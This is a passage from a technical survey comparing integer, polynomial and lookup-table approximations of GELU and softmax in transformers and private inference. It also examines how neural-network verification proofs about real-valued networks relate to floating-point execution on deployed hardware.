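At $x=1$, $u$ is 0.7071 and $L(u)=-0.2888\times(-1.0619)^2+1=0.6743$, while the exact erf is 0.6827. This gives an i-GELU of 0.8372, compared with the true 0.8413.

Kim and colleagues report a maximum error of 0.018 for i-GELU on inputs from −4 to 4, slightly less than the sigmoid formula's 0.020. h-GELU, another integer-friendly approximation, replaces the sigmoid with straight lines and has a maximum error of 0.068. The error of i-GELU is largest near $|x|=2.35$. At $x=-2.35$ it returns −0.0039, where GELU is −0.0221, and below about −2.50 it returns exactly 0. At zero, $L$ jumps from −0.096 to 0.096 and the slope of i-GELU jumps from 0.452 to 0.548, so a verifier that assumes a continuous derivative would be wrong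 about this function.

For an input $x=Sq$ with code $q$ and scale $S$, I-BERT avoids real-valued arithmetic at run time by moving the scale into the constants:

$$a(Sq+b)^2+c=aS^2\left[\left(q+\frac bS\right)^2+\frac{c}{aS^2}\right]$$

The two fractions depend only on the scale and the polynomial, so a developer can compute them in advance and round them down to integers $q_b$ and $q_c$. The device then computes $(q+q_b)^2+q_c$, and $aS^2$ becomes the scale of the result. With $S=1/64$, the input $x=1$ has code 64, and the calculation runs as follows:

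1. Dividing $x$ by $\sqrt2$ changes only the scale, which becomes $S'=S/\sqrt2\approx0.01105$. The code stays at 64.
2. The constants are $q_b=\lfloor-1.769/S'\rfloor=-161$ and $q_c=\lfloor1/(-0.2888\,S'^2)\rfloor=-28366$.
3. The polynomial gives $(64-161)^2-28366=-18957$. Its scale is about $-3.525\times10^{-5}$, so this represents 0.6683.
4. At that scale, the number 1 is also −28366. Adding it and multiplying by the input code gives $64\times(-47323)=-3028672$. The scale is now about $-2.754\times10^{-7}$, and the result represents 0.8342.

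The result is lower than 0.8372 mainly because $q_b$ was rounded from −160.11 to an integer. A scale of 1/1024 gives 0.8371, but the last product is then about $-1.2\times10^{10}$, too large for a 32-bit integer. Kim and colleagues point out that such large products are a reason to keep the degree low, since each multiplication can double the number of bits.

### I-BERT's exponential

For softmax, I-BERT subtracts the largest score, so that every input to the exponential is zero or negative. It then uses range reduction, like a math library, with another second-degree polynomial:

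$$x=-z\ln2+p,\qquad e^x\approx2^{-z}\left[0.3585\,(p+1.353)^2+0.344\right]$$

Here $z$ is a whole number and $p$ lies between $-\ln2$ and 0. Dividing by $2^z$ is a right shift by $z$ bits. When $x=-1$, we get $z=1$ and $p=-0.3069$. The bracket is then 0.7364, and halving it gives 0.3682. The true value is 0.3679.

Kim and colleagues report a maximum error of 0.0019 for this exponential, less than half the distance between neighbouring 8-bit output levels. Their introduction gives the same figure for softmax, though softmax also involves a sum and a division. With the printed constants, the exponential's error reaches 0.0021 near $p=-0.14$, probably because the paper rounds the constants to a few digits. A proof should use a bound computed from the constants in the deployed code.

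The approximation isn't monotonic either. Just above $-\ln2$ it returns 0.500093, but at $-\ln2$ $z$ increases by one and it returns 0.500137, so a slightly lower score can receive a slightly higher attention weight.

The integer version adds another error because it rounds $\ln2$ down to a multiple of the scale. With a scale of 1/64, $\ln2$ becomes 44/64, or 0.6875. For $x=-7$ this gives $z=10$ and $p=-0.125$, and the result is about 5 per cent too low. Math libraries split $\ln2$ into two constants to prevent this error. I-BERT reduces it by applying its functions to 32-bit sums, which can have much finer scales than 8-bit activations.

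### Accuracy and output error

Kim and colleagues tested I-BERT with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. With I-BERT, the average score rose from 86.0 to 86.3 for the base model and from 89.0 to 89.5 for the large one. On an Nvidia T4 GPU, the integer versions of BERT ran on average 3.1 to 3.6 times as fast as the 32-bit floating-point models. On four tasks, the large model averaged 92.7 with i-GELU, 92.3 with exact GELU and 92.0 with h-GELU. The researchers have no explanation for why i-GELU scored higher than exact GELU.

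The quantized models were fine-tuned after conversion, so their gains over the originals may come from the additional training or from chance. The scores show that a network with i-GELU can perform as well as the original, but not that the two networks return similar outputs.

In *Reusing Softmax Hardware Unit for GELU Computation in Transformers*, Peltekis, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2024) ran BERT in 32-bit floating point and replaced only GELU with i-GELU. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points on seven of eight GLUE test sets and rose by 0.8 points on the other. But the model's outputs differed from the original's by 0.054 to 0.179 on average, depending on the task. So a proof that one class leads another by 0.05 in the original network may not hold for the version with i-GELU.

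Their own design computes GELU's tanh formula on a circuit built for softmax, using the identity

$$\frac{1+\tanh k}{2}=\frac{e^k}{e^k+e^{-k}}$$

The right-hand side is the first output of a softmax over the two scores $k$ and $-k$. Eight line segments approximate each exponential. The average output error was 0.004 to 0.015, about a tenth of i-GELU's, even though this version also approximated softmax.

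### Shifts instead of multiplications in I-ViT

Li and Gu (2022), in *I-ViT*, removed most of the remaining multiplications for Vision Transformers. They start from $e^x=2^{x\log_2e}$ and approximate $\log_2e\approx1.4427$ by 1.4375, which is $1+\tfrac12-\tfrac1{16}$. Multiplying an integer $I$ by this constant takes two shifts, one addition and one subtraction:

$$I+(I\gg1)-(I\gg4)$$

I-ViT applies the whole part of the exponent as a shift, as I-BERT does. For the fractional part $f$, between −1 and 0, it uses the straight line $2^f\approx1+f/2$, where another shift halves $f$. The line is up to 6.1 per cent too high. At $x=-1$ the exponent is −1.4375, which splits into −1 and −0.4375. The line gives 0.78125 for the fractional part, and the shift for the whole part halves this to 0.3906. The true value is 0.3679, and I-BERT gives 0.3682.

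ShiftGELU, the matching activation, starts from the sigmoid formula $x\,\sigma(1.702x)$ and replaces 1.702 with $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16}=1.6875$. It computes the sigmoid as a quotient of two exponentials. Like softmax, it first subtracts the largest value in the vector from the exponents. With the straight-line approximation, this subtraction no longer cancels out, so a verifier can't treat ShiftGELU as a function of a single input. For example, before integer rounding, an input of 1 gives 0.836 when it is alone in its vector and 0.842 when another neuron in the vector has an input of 3.

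Li and Gu report image classification accuracy similar to or slightly higher than that of the floating-point models, with a speedup of 3.72 to 4.11 times on a GPU. *I-Segmenter* (2025) applied the same functions to semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The integer softmax retained accuracy there, but ShiftGELU differed too much from GELU. Quantizing a trained model didn't work well, and training with simulated quantization was unstable. Success in image classification is therefore limited evidence that an approximation will work for another task.

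### Powers of two in SOLE

*SOLE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 1.4375 but rounds the whole exponent, so each exponential is a power of two. The circuit needs to store only the exponent, which takes 4 bits, while I-BERT's intermediate values take 32.

The division becomes equally coarse. If the sum of the exponentials is $2^{k_S}(1+s)$, with $s$ between 0 and 1, and a score's own exponential is $2^{-k}$, the output is

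$$2^{-(k+k_S)}\times\begin{cases}0.818 & \text{if } s<\tfrac12\\ 0.568 & \text{if } s\ge\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

The two constants make the error zero on average if $s$ is uniformly distributed. For the scores 100 and 99, SOLE rounds the exponentials to 1 and 1/2, which add up to 1.5, and returns weights of 0.568 and 0.284, which add up to 0.852, instead of exact softmax's 0.731 and 0.269. Even a score far above all the others gets a weight of at most 0.818, so a proof that relies on softmax weights adding up to 1 doesn't apply to this circuit.

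Accuracy nevertheless fell only slightly, even though Wang and colleagues did not retrain the networks to compensate for the approximation. They also replaced layer normalization, another nonlinear step in transformers, with a low-precision version. Across image classifiers and a BERT model, 32-bit networks lost at most 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, and about 0.4 on average. DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier, fell from 72.21 to 71.33 per cent.

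In a simulated 28-nanometre process, SOLE's softmax circuit was 3.04 times as energy-efficient and 2.82 times as area-efficient as Softermax, a design from 2021. The researchers also estimated the speed of whole networks relative to the 32-bit versions on a GPU. Converting only the matrix multiplications to 8 bits made the networks 1.10 to 1.28 times as fast, and adding SOLE's circuits raised this to between 1.50 and 2.09 times.

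### Polynomials for encrypted data

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties run a network without seeing its inputs. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) splits each secret number into three random-looking parts that add up to it modulo a power of two, and gives each of three servers two of the parts. The servers can add secret numbers without communicating, but must exchange messages to multiply them. Comparisons also require a lot of communication.

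Homomorphic encryption, the main alternative, lets a single server compute on encrypted numbers, but the most common schemes offer only addition, multiplication and ways to rearrange the numbers. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that CKKS, the preferred scheme for neural networks, also leaves some noise in the decrypted result. Encryption is randomized, so two runs on the same input can return slightly different numbers. The TFHE scheme supports lookup tables, but it encrypts one value at a time and is much less efficient.

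Both approaches are slow even for networks without GELU. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed an hour and 371 gigabytes of communication to run ResNet-50, an image classifier, over a wide-area network.

PUMA uses polynomials only between −4 and 3, since GELU is almost linear outside that range. With rounded coefficients, its function is:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)\approx\begin{cases}0 & x<-4\\ -0.011034x^3-0.118076x^2-0.422266x-0.505403 & -4\le x<-1.95\\ 0.0018067x^6-0.0376882x^4+0.3603293x^2+0.5x+0.0085263 & -1.95\le x\le3\\ x & x>3\end{cases}$$

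The sixth-degree polynomial has no $x^3$ or $x^5$ term because $\mathrm{GELU}(x)-x/2$ takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$. The servers compute $x^2$, $x^3$, $x^4$ and $x^6$ once and use them for both polynomials. They also make three secret comparisons to select the right piece, since no server may learn which one applies.

Dong and colleagues report a maximum error below 0.01403. But with their published coefficients, the function returns 3.0159 at $x=3$, where GELU is 2.9960, so the error there is 0.0199. The reported figure probably comes from sample points that missed the last few hundredths of the interval. Just above 3 the output drops to 3, so the function is neither continuous nor monotonic there, although exact GELU is increasing.

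For softmax, PUMA computes $e^x$ as $(1+x/32)^{32}$, which takes five successive squarings, and returns 0 for $x$ below −14. At $x=-1$ this gives 0.3621 instead of 0.3679. The relative error grows as $x$ decreases and reaches 35 per cent at $x=-5$, but the true value there is only 0.0067.

PUMA runs trained models without changing their weights, and Dong and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of the unencrypted models. With PUMA, the seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-7B took around five minutes to produce one token.

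Other systems use simpler polynomials to save time. *BOLT* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses a degree-four polynomial for the middle part of GELU. A fourth power takes only two successive squarings. *Nimbus* (2024) fits low-degree polynomials to the distribution of inputs seen in practice, and reports an average accuracy loss of 0.08 per cent. Such a fit reduces the error where inputs are common but may allow a larger error where they are rare, and a proof has to account for the larger error.

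A similar issue affects cryptographic proofs of inference, which let a server show that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) tabulates GELU's tanh formula at 2,048 points between −6 and 6, because a degree-7 polynomial would need seven multiplications per value instead of one table query. In its measurements, the probability of an input falling outside this range was below $10^{-7}$. If that figure applies to each activation, the smallest GPT-2, which evaluates GELU 36,864 times per token, could have an input outside the range as often as once in about 270 tokens. The cryptographic proof also establishes only that the server used the table, not how close the table is to GELU or whether the model's answer is safe.

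### Networks retrained around a polynomial

MPCFormer goes further and replaces GELU with a single quadratic for all inputs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference*, give it as

$$0.125x^2+0.25x+0.5$$

This needs no comparisons and only one multiplication of secret numbers, but it is a poor approximation of GELU:

| Input | Exact GELU | i-GELU | PUMA | MPCFormer |
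|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.0001 | 0 | 0.0006 | 1.5 |
| −1 | −0.1587 | −0.1628 | −0.1670 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.8413 | 0.8372 | 0.8330 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 2.9960 | 3 | 3.0159 | 2.375 |

At $x=-4$, the quadratic returns 1.5, while GELU is almost 0. The quadratic's minimum is 0.375, so it can't bring a neuron's output close to 0 as GELU does for large negative inputs.

A trained network would probably fail if a developer inserted this quadratic without further training. In *MPCFormer*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2022) therefore use knowledge distillation, which trains the modified network to imitate the original so that its weights adapt to the quadratic. They report that the modified network keeps 97 per cent of BERT-Base's performance on GLUE and runs 2.2 times as fast as the original under secure computation.

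*SecFormer* (2024) found larger losses for MPCFormer, whose version of BERT-Large failed completely on one GLUE task. The paper's own system keeps an accurate GELU but replaces softmax with a quadratic form. After distillation, its average score for BERT-Large was 80.8, compared with 82.1 for the original model. *SecFormer* attributes most of the difference between the two systems to MPCFormer's quadratic GELU. This evidence comes from a competitor, but it suggests that retraining can't always make up for such a coarse replacement.

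Fully homomorphic inference gives even more reason to change the network, because schemes without efficient comparisons can't easily select between the pieces of a function like PUMA's. Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues therefore convert a whole transformer to polynomials in *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*.

After distillation, the reference network for a proof uses the quadratic and the new weights in exact arithmetic. The execution errors are the rounding in fixed-point arithmetic and, with CKKS, the noise that remains after decryption. The quadratic's difference of 1.5 from GELU at $x=-4$ isn't an execution error, and putting the exact GELU back would make the network less faithful to what its developers trained and tested.

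A bound on the activation error alone can't extend a proof about the original BERT to the distilled network, because the weights have changed too. The same applies to I-BERT after fine-tuning, even though i-GELU stays within 0.018 of GELU. PUMA keeps the original weights, so the distance between its approximation and GELU can be used in a deviation bound.

The quadratic makes it harder to bound how rounding errors spread through the retrained network. GELU's slope never exceeds about 1.13, so an error in its input grows by at most that factor. The quadratic's slope is $0.25x+0.25$, which is 2.75 at $x=10$ and grows without limit as $x$ increases, so a verifier first needs a limit on the inputs to each activation.

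## Which function a verification claim is about

Verifiers that accept sigmoid or GELU directly treat the activation as a smooth function and prove a statement about real numbers. They don't model the lookup table, short polynomial or GPU instruction that may approximate it. However, the people who test these verifiers run the network on a processor, where the proved statement can be false.

### What GenBaB and Marabou prove

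Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe GenBaB, a method for networks with sigmoid, tanh, GELU and other nonlinear functions. It is part of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. The claims it proves have the form

$$h(x)>0\quad\text{for every }x\in\mathcal C,$$

where $\mathcal C$ is a region of real-valued inputs and $h$ combines the network with the property. For robustness, $h$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

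GenBaB encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines. It substitutes these bounds layer by layer until it has a linear bound for the whole network, $h(x)\ge A\cdot x+c$. If each input coordinate may differ from $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the smallest value of this bound is

$$A\cdot x_0-\varepsilon\sum_i|A_i|+c$$

A positive value proves the claim. Otherwise, GenBaB splits the input range of one neuron in two, encloses the function more tightly on each part and tries again. It looks up good splitting points in a precomputed table. A poor entry can slow the search but doesn't make the proof wrong, because the lines are valid wherever the split occurs.

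For a GELU whose input range contains zero, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve and the lower line is a tangent. Between −1 and 1, the erf formula allows the bounds

$$0.5x\;\le\;\mathrm{GELU}(x)\;\le\;0.5x+0.341345$$

With the tanh formula, the last constant is 0.341192. A verifier using it can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 0.8412 on this interval, but the erf version returns 0.841345 at $x=1$. Shi and colleagues write "GeLU(x)" without giving a formula. Their code runs on PyTorch, where the erf form is the default, so they probably mean that one. Anyone who relies on such a proof should check that the verifier and the exported model use the same formula.

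The claim does not account for rounding in the deployed network. The verifier also computes in floating point, so it must round its bounds outwards to give a guarantee even for the exact network.

According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), Marabou, another verifier, began as a new implementation of an earlier procedure, Reluplex, with its own linear programming engine. Linear programs have real-valued variables, so their constraints also describe a network computed in exact arithmetic.

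Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on 100 robustness claims about a GELU network with four layers of 100 neurons. It proved 82, compared with 44 for α,β-CROWN without splitting. They had first removed every claim for which an attack found a counterexample. Such an attack runs the network in floating point, so strictly it refutes the claim only for the executed network. The distinction rarely matters if the violation is much larger than the rounding error.

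Attacks can also expose faulty proofs. In 2022, Wu and colleagues reported that Marabou had proven 96 of 100 claims about one sigmoid network, but Shi and colleagues found counterexamples to eight of the 100. At least four of the proven claims therefore fail when the network is run. These counts aren't enough to tell whether rounding or a mistake in the verifier is responsible, but Shi and colleagues doubt that the result is fully valid.

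### What an ONNX file leaves open

A verifier usually reads the network from an ONNX file. Each weight in the file is a floating-point number and therefore also an exact real number. If every operator stands for its mathematical definition, the file describes exactly one real-valued network. It describes the execution less completely:

| Part of the network | What the file fixes | What the runtime chooses |
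|---|---|---|
| GELU | The erf or tanh formula | The polynomial, table or hardware instruction for erf or tanh |
| Weighted sums | The weights and the inputs they multiply | The algorithm, the order of additions and the use of fused multiply-adds |
| Numbers | The format of stored values | The precision of intermediate results |

The order of additions alone leaves many possibilities. There are three ways to add up three numbers in pairs, 15 ways for four numbers and more than 34 million for ten. A neuron connected to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image adds up 784 products.

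The choice of algorithm can matter too. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, note that the usual definition of robustness doesn't specify the network's computation down to the last bit. They therefore treat five PyTorch implementations of the same convolution, two for CPUs and three for Nvidia GPUs, as five candidate definitions of the network. One uses the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors. In their tests on a set of handwritten digits, the implementations usually produced different errors in the first layer's outputs.

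### How VNN-COMP checks a counterexample

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers every year on a common set of problems. α,β-CROWN took first place in 2025 and 2026. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one, but the organizers generally don't know the correct answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the tool reporting the violation has to supply a counterexample.

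Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that they check a tool's counterexample by running the submitted input through ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. They use the resulting output and ignore the one the tool submitted. The result of an execution can therefore take precedence over a proof about the real-valued network.

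Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, which could make two contradictory answers correct. Suppose a property covers inputs up to 1, but the tolerance admits 1.00005. A verifier could prove the property for the original region while another tool finds a violation just outside it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, therefore introduced a stricter rule. The input must now satisfy its constraints exactly, and the output determines the score:

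| Output in ONNX Runtime | Tool that submitted the counterexample | Tools that reported a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | Full points | Penalty |
| Counts as a violation only with a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ | Full points | No penalty |

The rule can still penalize a correct proof. Suppose the correct class leads by at least 0.00001 in exact arithmetic for every allowed input, but rounding in ONNX Runtime changes the lead to −0.00001 at one input. A verifier that proves the lead is positive is right about the smooth network, but its proof counts as incorrect if another tool submits that input. Such cases are probably rare unless somebody searches for them.

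Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference output is computed in finite precision and may differ from the result in real arithmetic, which many verification algorithms assume. They fix the versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python so that others can reproduce the decision, but say that borderline cases still depend on the implementation. The check also runs on the type of machine each team chose for its tool, so the reference may vary slightly between teams.

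### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) precisely defines the two kinds of claim. The theoretical network is a function $f$ on real numbers. The deployed network $r$ also depends on the deployment environment $\mathcal E$, and its value for each input is the set of all outputs that the environment can return with nonzero probability. This set has one element if the environment always computes in the same way, but it can have several if a GPU adds partial sums in a varying order.

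Suppose the property requires outputs of at least zero on a region $D$. A theoretically sound verifier approves the network only if

$$f(x)\ge0\quad\text{for every }x\in D$$

A practically sound verifier approves it only if

$$z\ge0\quad\text{for every representable }x\in D\text{ and every }z\in r(x;\mathcal E)$$

Neither statement implies the other. Rounding can push a positive output below zero or turn a slightly negative one into zero. The set of inputs also differs. If a camera stores each pixel as an 8-bit code and the allowed change is one code up or down, the device can receive only three values per pixel. A proof for the theoretical network has to cover all the real numbers in between, and a violation at one of those numbers may never occur on the device.

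To compare the two kinds of soundness, Szász and colleagues consider a plain sum of fixed numbers, without weights or activations. A verifier can bound it with interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound after each addition and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. The earlier example of 1 plus $2^{-24}$ plus $2^{-24}$ shows what can go wrong in 32-bit arithmetic:

| Order | Executed result | Interval |
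|---|---|---|
| $(1+2^{-24})+2^{-24}$ | $1$ | From $1$ to $1+2^{-22}$ |
| $1+(2^{-24}+2^{-24})$ | $1+2^{-23}$ | Only $1+2^{-23}$ |

The exact sum is $1+2^{-23}$, and both intervals contain it. Szász and colleagues prove that this holds for any sum and any order, so interval arithmetic is theoretically sound. But the second interval doesn't contain 1, the result a device gets when it adds in the first order. A verifier that adds in the second order would prove that the sum is greater than 1, which is true in exact arithmetic but false on that device.

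Their second proposition generalizes the example. If an environment allows additions in any order, then for every fixed rounding mode there is a sum and an order for which the interval misses a possible output.

In the table, the first interval covers both executed results because its order produces the smallest result. A verifier that uses the order with the smallest result gets a valid lower bound for every order, and one that uses the order with the largest result gets a valid upper bound. But these orders are difficult to find. Szász and colleagues show that adding the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always work, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. If a device always uses one known order, the verifier can use it too.

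More elaborate verifiers have the same limitation. DeepPoly and the CROWN family track linear bounds, but for a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic. Verifiers based on zonotopes, another way to describe sets of possible values, compute slightly wider intervals, but these can still miss an output.

A verifier doesn't have to find the smallest output, however. It only needs a number that is certainly no larger. For $n$ numbers in 32-bit arithmetic with rounding to nearest, a standard bound limits the error of every order at once, as long as nothing overflows:

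$$|\text{computed sum}-\text{exact sum}|\;\le\;(n-1)\,2^{-24}\sum_i|x_i|$$

For 100 numbers no larger than 1, this bound is at most 0.0006. If a sum contains huge numbers that cancel, the bound is wide, and the verifier would not approve the network. It would also fail to approve some safe networks. A proof can therefore cover all orders of summation, but doing so makes it weaker.

Developers don't always make clear which kind of soundness they mean. The team behind PyRAT, which came third in both competitions, claims "floating-point soundness" for its treatment of sigmoid, softmax and other functions. The description of PyRAT in the report by Kaulen and colleagues doesn't specify a math library or order of operations, so the team probably means that PyRAT accounts for rounding in its own calculations.

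### Failures on executed networks

Jia and Rinard showed that a network can violate a verified claim when it is run, even if nobody has tampered with its weights. They trained networks to be robust on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, then checked them with MIPVerify. For each of the five PyTorch implementations, they found pairs of images that contradicted MIPVerify's result. MIPVerify reported that no image within the allowed distance of the first could change the predicted class, but the implementation assigned a different class to the second image, which was within that distance.

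Such pairs are possible because some inputs satisfy the property with almost no slack. Let $m(x)$ be the smallest lead of the correct class among all allowed changes to an image $x$. For a continuous network, $m$ is also continuous. It is positive for a robustly classified image and negative for an image that the network assigns to another class. Along a path from the first image to the second, $m$ takes every value in between, including $10^{-9}$. At that point the robustness claim is true for the theoretical network, but a rounding error larger than $10^{-9}$ can make it false for the implementation. If an implementation's errors can lower the lead at all, some inputs have too little slack to absorb them, however accurate the implementation is.

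Rounding errors are also irregular. When Jia and Rinard changed a single input value by up to $10^{-6}$, the outputs fluctuated unpredictably, even though the exact network was linear in that range because no ReLU neuron switched on or off.

These failures don't cleanly separate theoretical from practical soundness. MIPVerify relies on a commercial solver that computes in floating point without exact guarantees, so some of its verdicts may be wrong even for the theoretical network. Szász and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the deployment environment by modifying an existing digit classifier so that its behaviour depends on the environment's precision or order of additions.

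The environment can greatly affect a network's accuracy. On a GPU with PyTorch, one modified network classified 98.11 per cent of the test digits correctly when it received them in batches of ten, but only 0.11 per cent when it received them one at a time.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on networks of this kind. A configuration passed if it never certified any of the first 100 test images as robust:

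| What the network's behaviour depends on | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Precision | None |
| Order of additions, easy case | All ten |
| Order of additions, harder case | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono |
| Order of additions, hardest case | None |

MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three configurations of β-CROWN passed only the easy case. In that case the network misbehaves in exact arithmetic too, so theoretical soundness is enough to find the fault. In the two harder cases, the network behaves normally in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that approves it is right about the theoretical network. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes in the harder case to luck, for example because some of these verifiers happen to use wider intervals.

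The hardest case is the least realistic. None of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered the bad behaviour, although other orders of addition would. They argue that verifiers should still detect this behaviour, because it is very hard to list every order that a complex environment might use.

These networks were built deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary training produces similar problems. The networks also use only ReLU. A network with GELU or softmax has another source of variation, because its activation code can differ between environments.

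### How far the two networks can differ

Park and colleagues' theorem on exact representation, introduced in the section on math libraries, helps show how little we may learn about the deployed network from the theoretical one. The clearest case is a network whose activation is the identity, which returns its input unchanged. In exact arithmetic, such a network is an affine map, a weighted sum plus a constant, so a verifier could find its largest and smallest values on a box directly.

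In floating-point arithmetic, every addition and multiplication rounds its result, and rounding is nonlinear. Park and colleagues prove that four layers are enough for a network with identity activations to represent any function from a wide range of floating-point numbers to floating-point numbers. Some weights therefore give a network that is affine in exact arithmetic but, when deployed, computes something like a classifier with a complicated boundary. A correct proof about the affine map would not apply to that classifier.

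Rounding can also prevent networks from representing functions that they could represent in exact arithmetic. The cosine is so flat near zero that a correctly rounded version returns 1 for every sufficiently small input. As a result, networks with this activation can't represent every function on the 32-bit numbers between $-2^{26}$ and $2^{26}$. For example, they can't return different outputs for zero and the smallest positive number, although suitable weights can separate any two inputs in exact arithmetic.

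For GELU, the theorem allows an error of up to 10 ulps on inputs from 0 to 8. Park and colleagues measured a maximum error of 9 ulps in 32-bit arithmetic and 2 ulps in half precision on that interval. They don't need an ulp bound for negative inputs, where the erf formula loses most of its significant digits.

The theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, so we can conclude little from it about an ordinary trained network. The proof chooses the weights for one order of additions and one implementation of the activation, so the same weights may represent a different function on another device. The theorem doesn't rule out a small deviation bound for a particular network with moderate weights, but it does mean that nobody can assume such a bound from the theoretical network's behaviour without examining the weights and the arithmetic.

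### What should a verifier prove?

One position is that a proof about the mathematical model is a legitimate result, and that applying it to a device requires a separate argument about the implementation. Most verification research takes this position in practice, often without stating it.

The main advantage of a proof about the smooth network is that it remains valid when a system update replaces the tanh routine, a new GPU computes exponentials differently or a server changes its batch size. A proof about one deployed network may have to be repeated after each of these changes. Real arithmetic also makes verification easier. When GenBaB substitutes one linear bound into another and collects the coefficients, it relies on algebraic laws that floating-point operations do not obey.

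Separating the two questions also makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If the smooth network violates the property, more accurate arithmetic won't help, and the developers have to change the weights. If only the executed network violates it, a more accurate kernel may be enough.

Szász and colleagues take the opposite position. They call the deployed model "a fundamentally different mathematical object" and want verification to target it directly, because users depend on what the device computes. They cite a 2025 paper by Cordeiro and colleagues, *Neural network verification is a programming language challenge*, which described the same problem and called it the implementation gap. Four people who wrote that paper also helped write the 2026 competition report, so some of the people who organize tests of real-valued proofs know this criticism well.

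The strongest support for this view comes from cases where someone else supplies the network. Jia and Rinard describe a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted model. An attacker could design that model to pass in exact arithmetic and fail on the company's hardware. The small size of rounding errors doesn't protect the company, because the attacker can choose weights that amplify them.

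But Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier. They expect one to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed and known order of operations, and they think the problem would otherwise take too much computation to be practical. Some researchers nevertheless work on verifying deployed networks, including Manino and colleagues, who verify networks as program code.

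The two positions lead to the same conclusion when a separate proof bounds how far the device can deviate from the smooth network and the verified margin is larger than that bound. If a verifier proves that the correct class leads by at least 0.01 on the smooth network, and a second proof shows that the device changes this lead by less than 0.001, the property holds on the device too. For a network with GELU, the second proof has to cover the choice of formula, the approximation of erf or tanh, and the rounding in every layer. Without it, the first proof establishes the property only for the smooth network.

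Quantized networks avoid part of the dispute. Jia and Rinard, and separately Szász and colleagues, suggest integer or fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution. Integer additions give the same result in any order unless they overflow. A lookup table may be much less accurate than a 32-bit library, but it makes it easier to state exactly which function the device computes, so a verifier can prove claims about that function.

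## Carrying a proof from a piecewise-linear surrogate to the executed function

A property that holds for a surrogate network also holds for the executed network if the bound on the difference between their outputs is smaller than the margin by which the surrogate satisfies the property. Both networks use the same weights, so the bound has to cover the difference between their activations and the rounding in the executed network's arithmetic.

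### Through the smooth network or directly

The usual route goes through the smooth network. One bound limits the distance between the surrogate and the smooth network, another limits the distance between the smooth and the executed network, and the property holds on the device if

$$\Delta_{\text{surrogate–smooth}}+\Delta_{\text{smooth–executed}}<\text{slack}$$

The first bound doesn't depend on the device, so a developer can prove it once and reuse it for every library and GPU. If a verifier such as GenBaB has proven the property for the smooth network itself, only the second bound is needed.

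Bounding the deviation through the smooth function can overstate it because this adds two worst-case errors. Suppose that at some input the surrogate returns 0.010 less than the sigmoid and a lookup table returns 0.008 less. They differ from each other by only 0.002, but adding the two errors gives 0.018. The surrogate can instead be compared directly with the executed function. The largest difference between them is never more than the sum of the two worst-case errors and is often smaller. However, the comparison covers only one executed function, so it must be repeated for each new table or kernel.

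### How errors pass through a layer

Either route requires tracking small errors through the network. Let $\delta_{\ell-1}$ bound how far any output of layer $\ell-1$ in the executed network can be from the same output in the smooth network. In the next layer, the smooth network computes weighted sums $a$ and applies the smooth function $\varphi$, while the executed network computes slightly different sums $\hat a$ and applies the executed function $\hat\varphi$.

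The sums differ for two reasons. Their inputs are off by up to $\delta_{\ell-1}$, and the arithmetic adds an error of its own, at most $\rho_\ell$. If $\|W_\ell\|$ is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one neuron, then

$$|\hat a-a|\le\|W_\ell\|\,\delta_{\ell-1}+\rho_\ell$$

To compare the activations, insert the smooth function's value at the executed sum:

$$\hat\varphi(\hat a)-\varphi(a)=\big[\hat\varphi(\hat a)-\varphi(\hat a)\big]+\big[\varphi(\hat a)-\varphi(a)\big]$$

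The first bracket compares two functions at the same input, so it is at most the activation error $\varepsilon_\ell$. The second compares the smooth function at two nearby inputs. If $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant, which for these functions is their steepest slope, this bracket is at most $L\,|\hat a-a|$. Together they give

$$\delta_\ell\le\varepsilon_\ell+L\big(\|W_\ell\|\,\delta_{\ell-1}+\rho_\ell\big)$$

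The constant $L$ is 1/4 for the sigmoid, 1 for tanh and ReLU, and about 1.13 for GELU. The recursion starts with $\delta_0=0$, or with the rounding error of the input if the device rounds it. An output layer without an activation has $\varepsilon=0$ and $L=1$.

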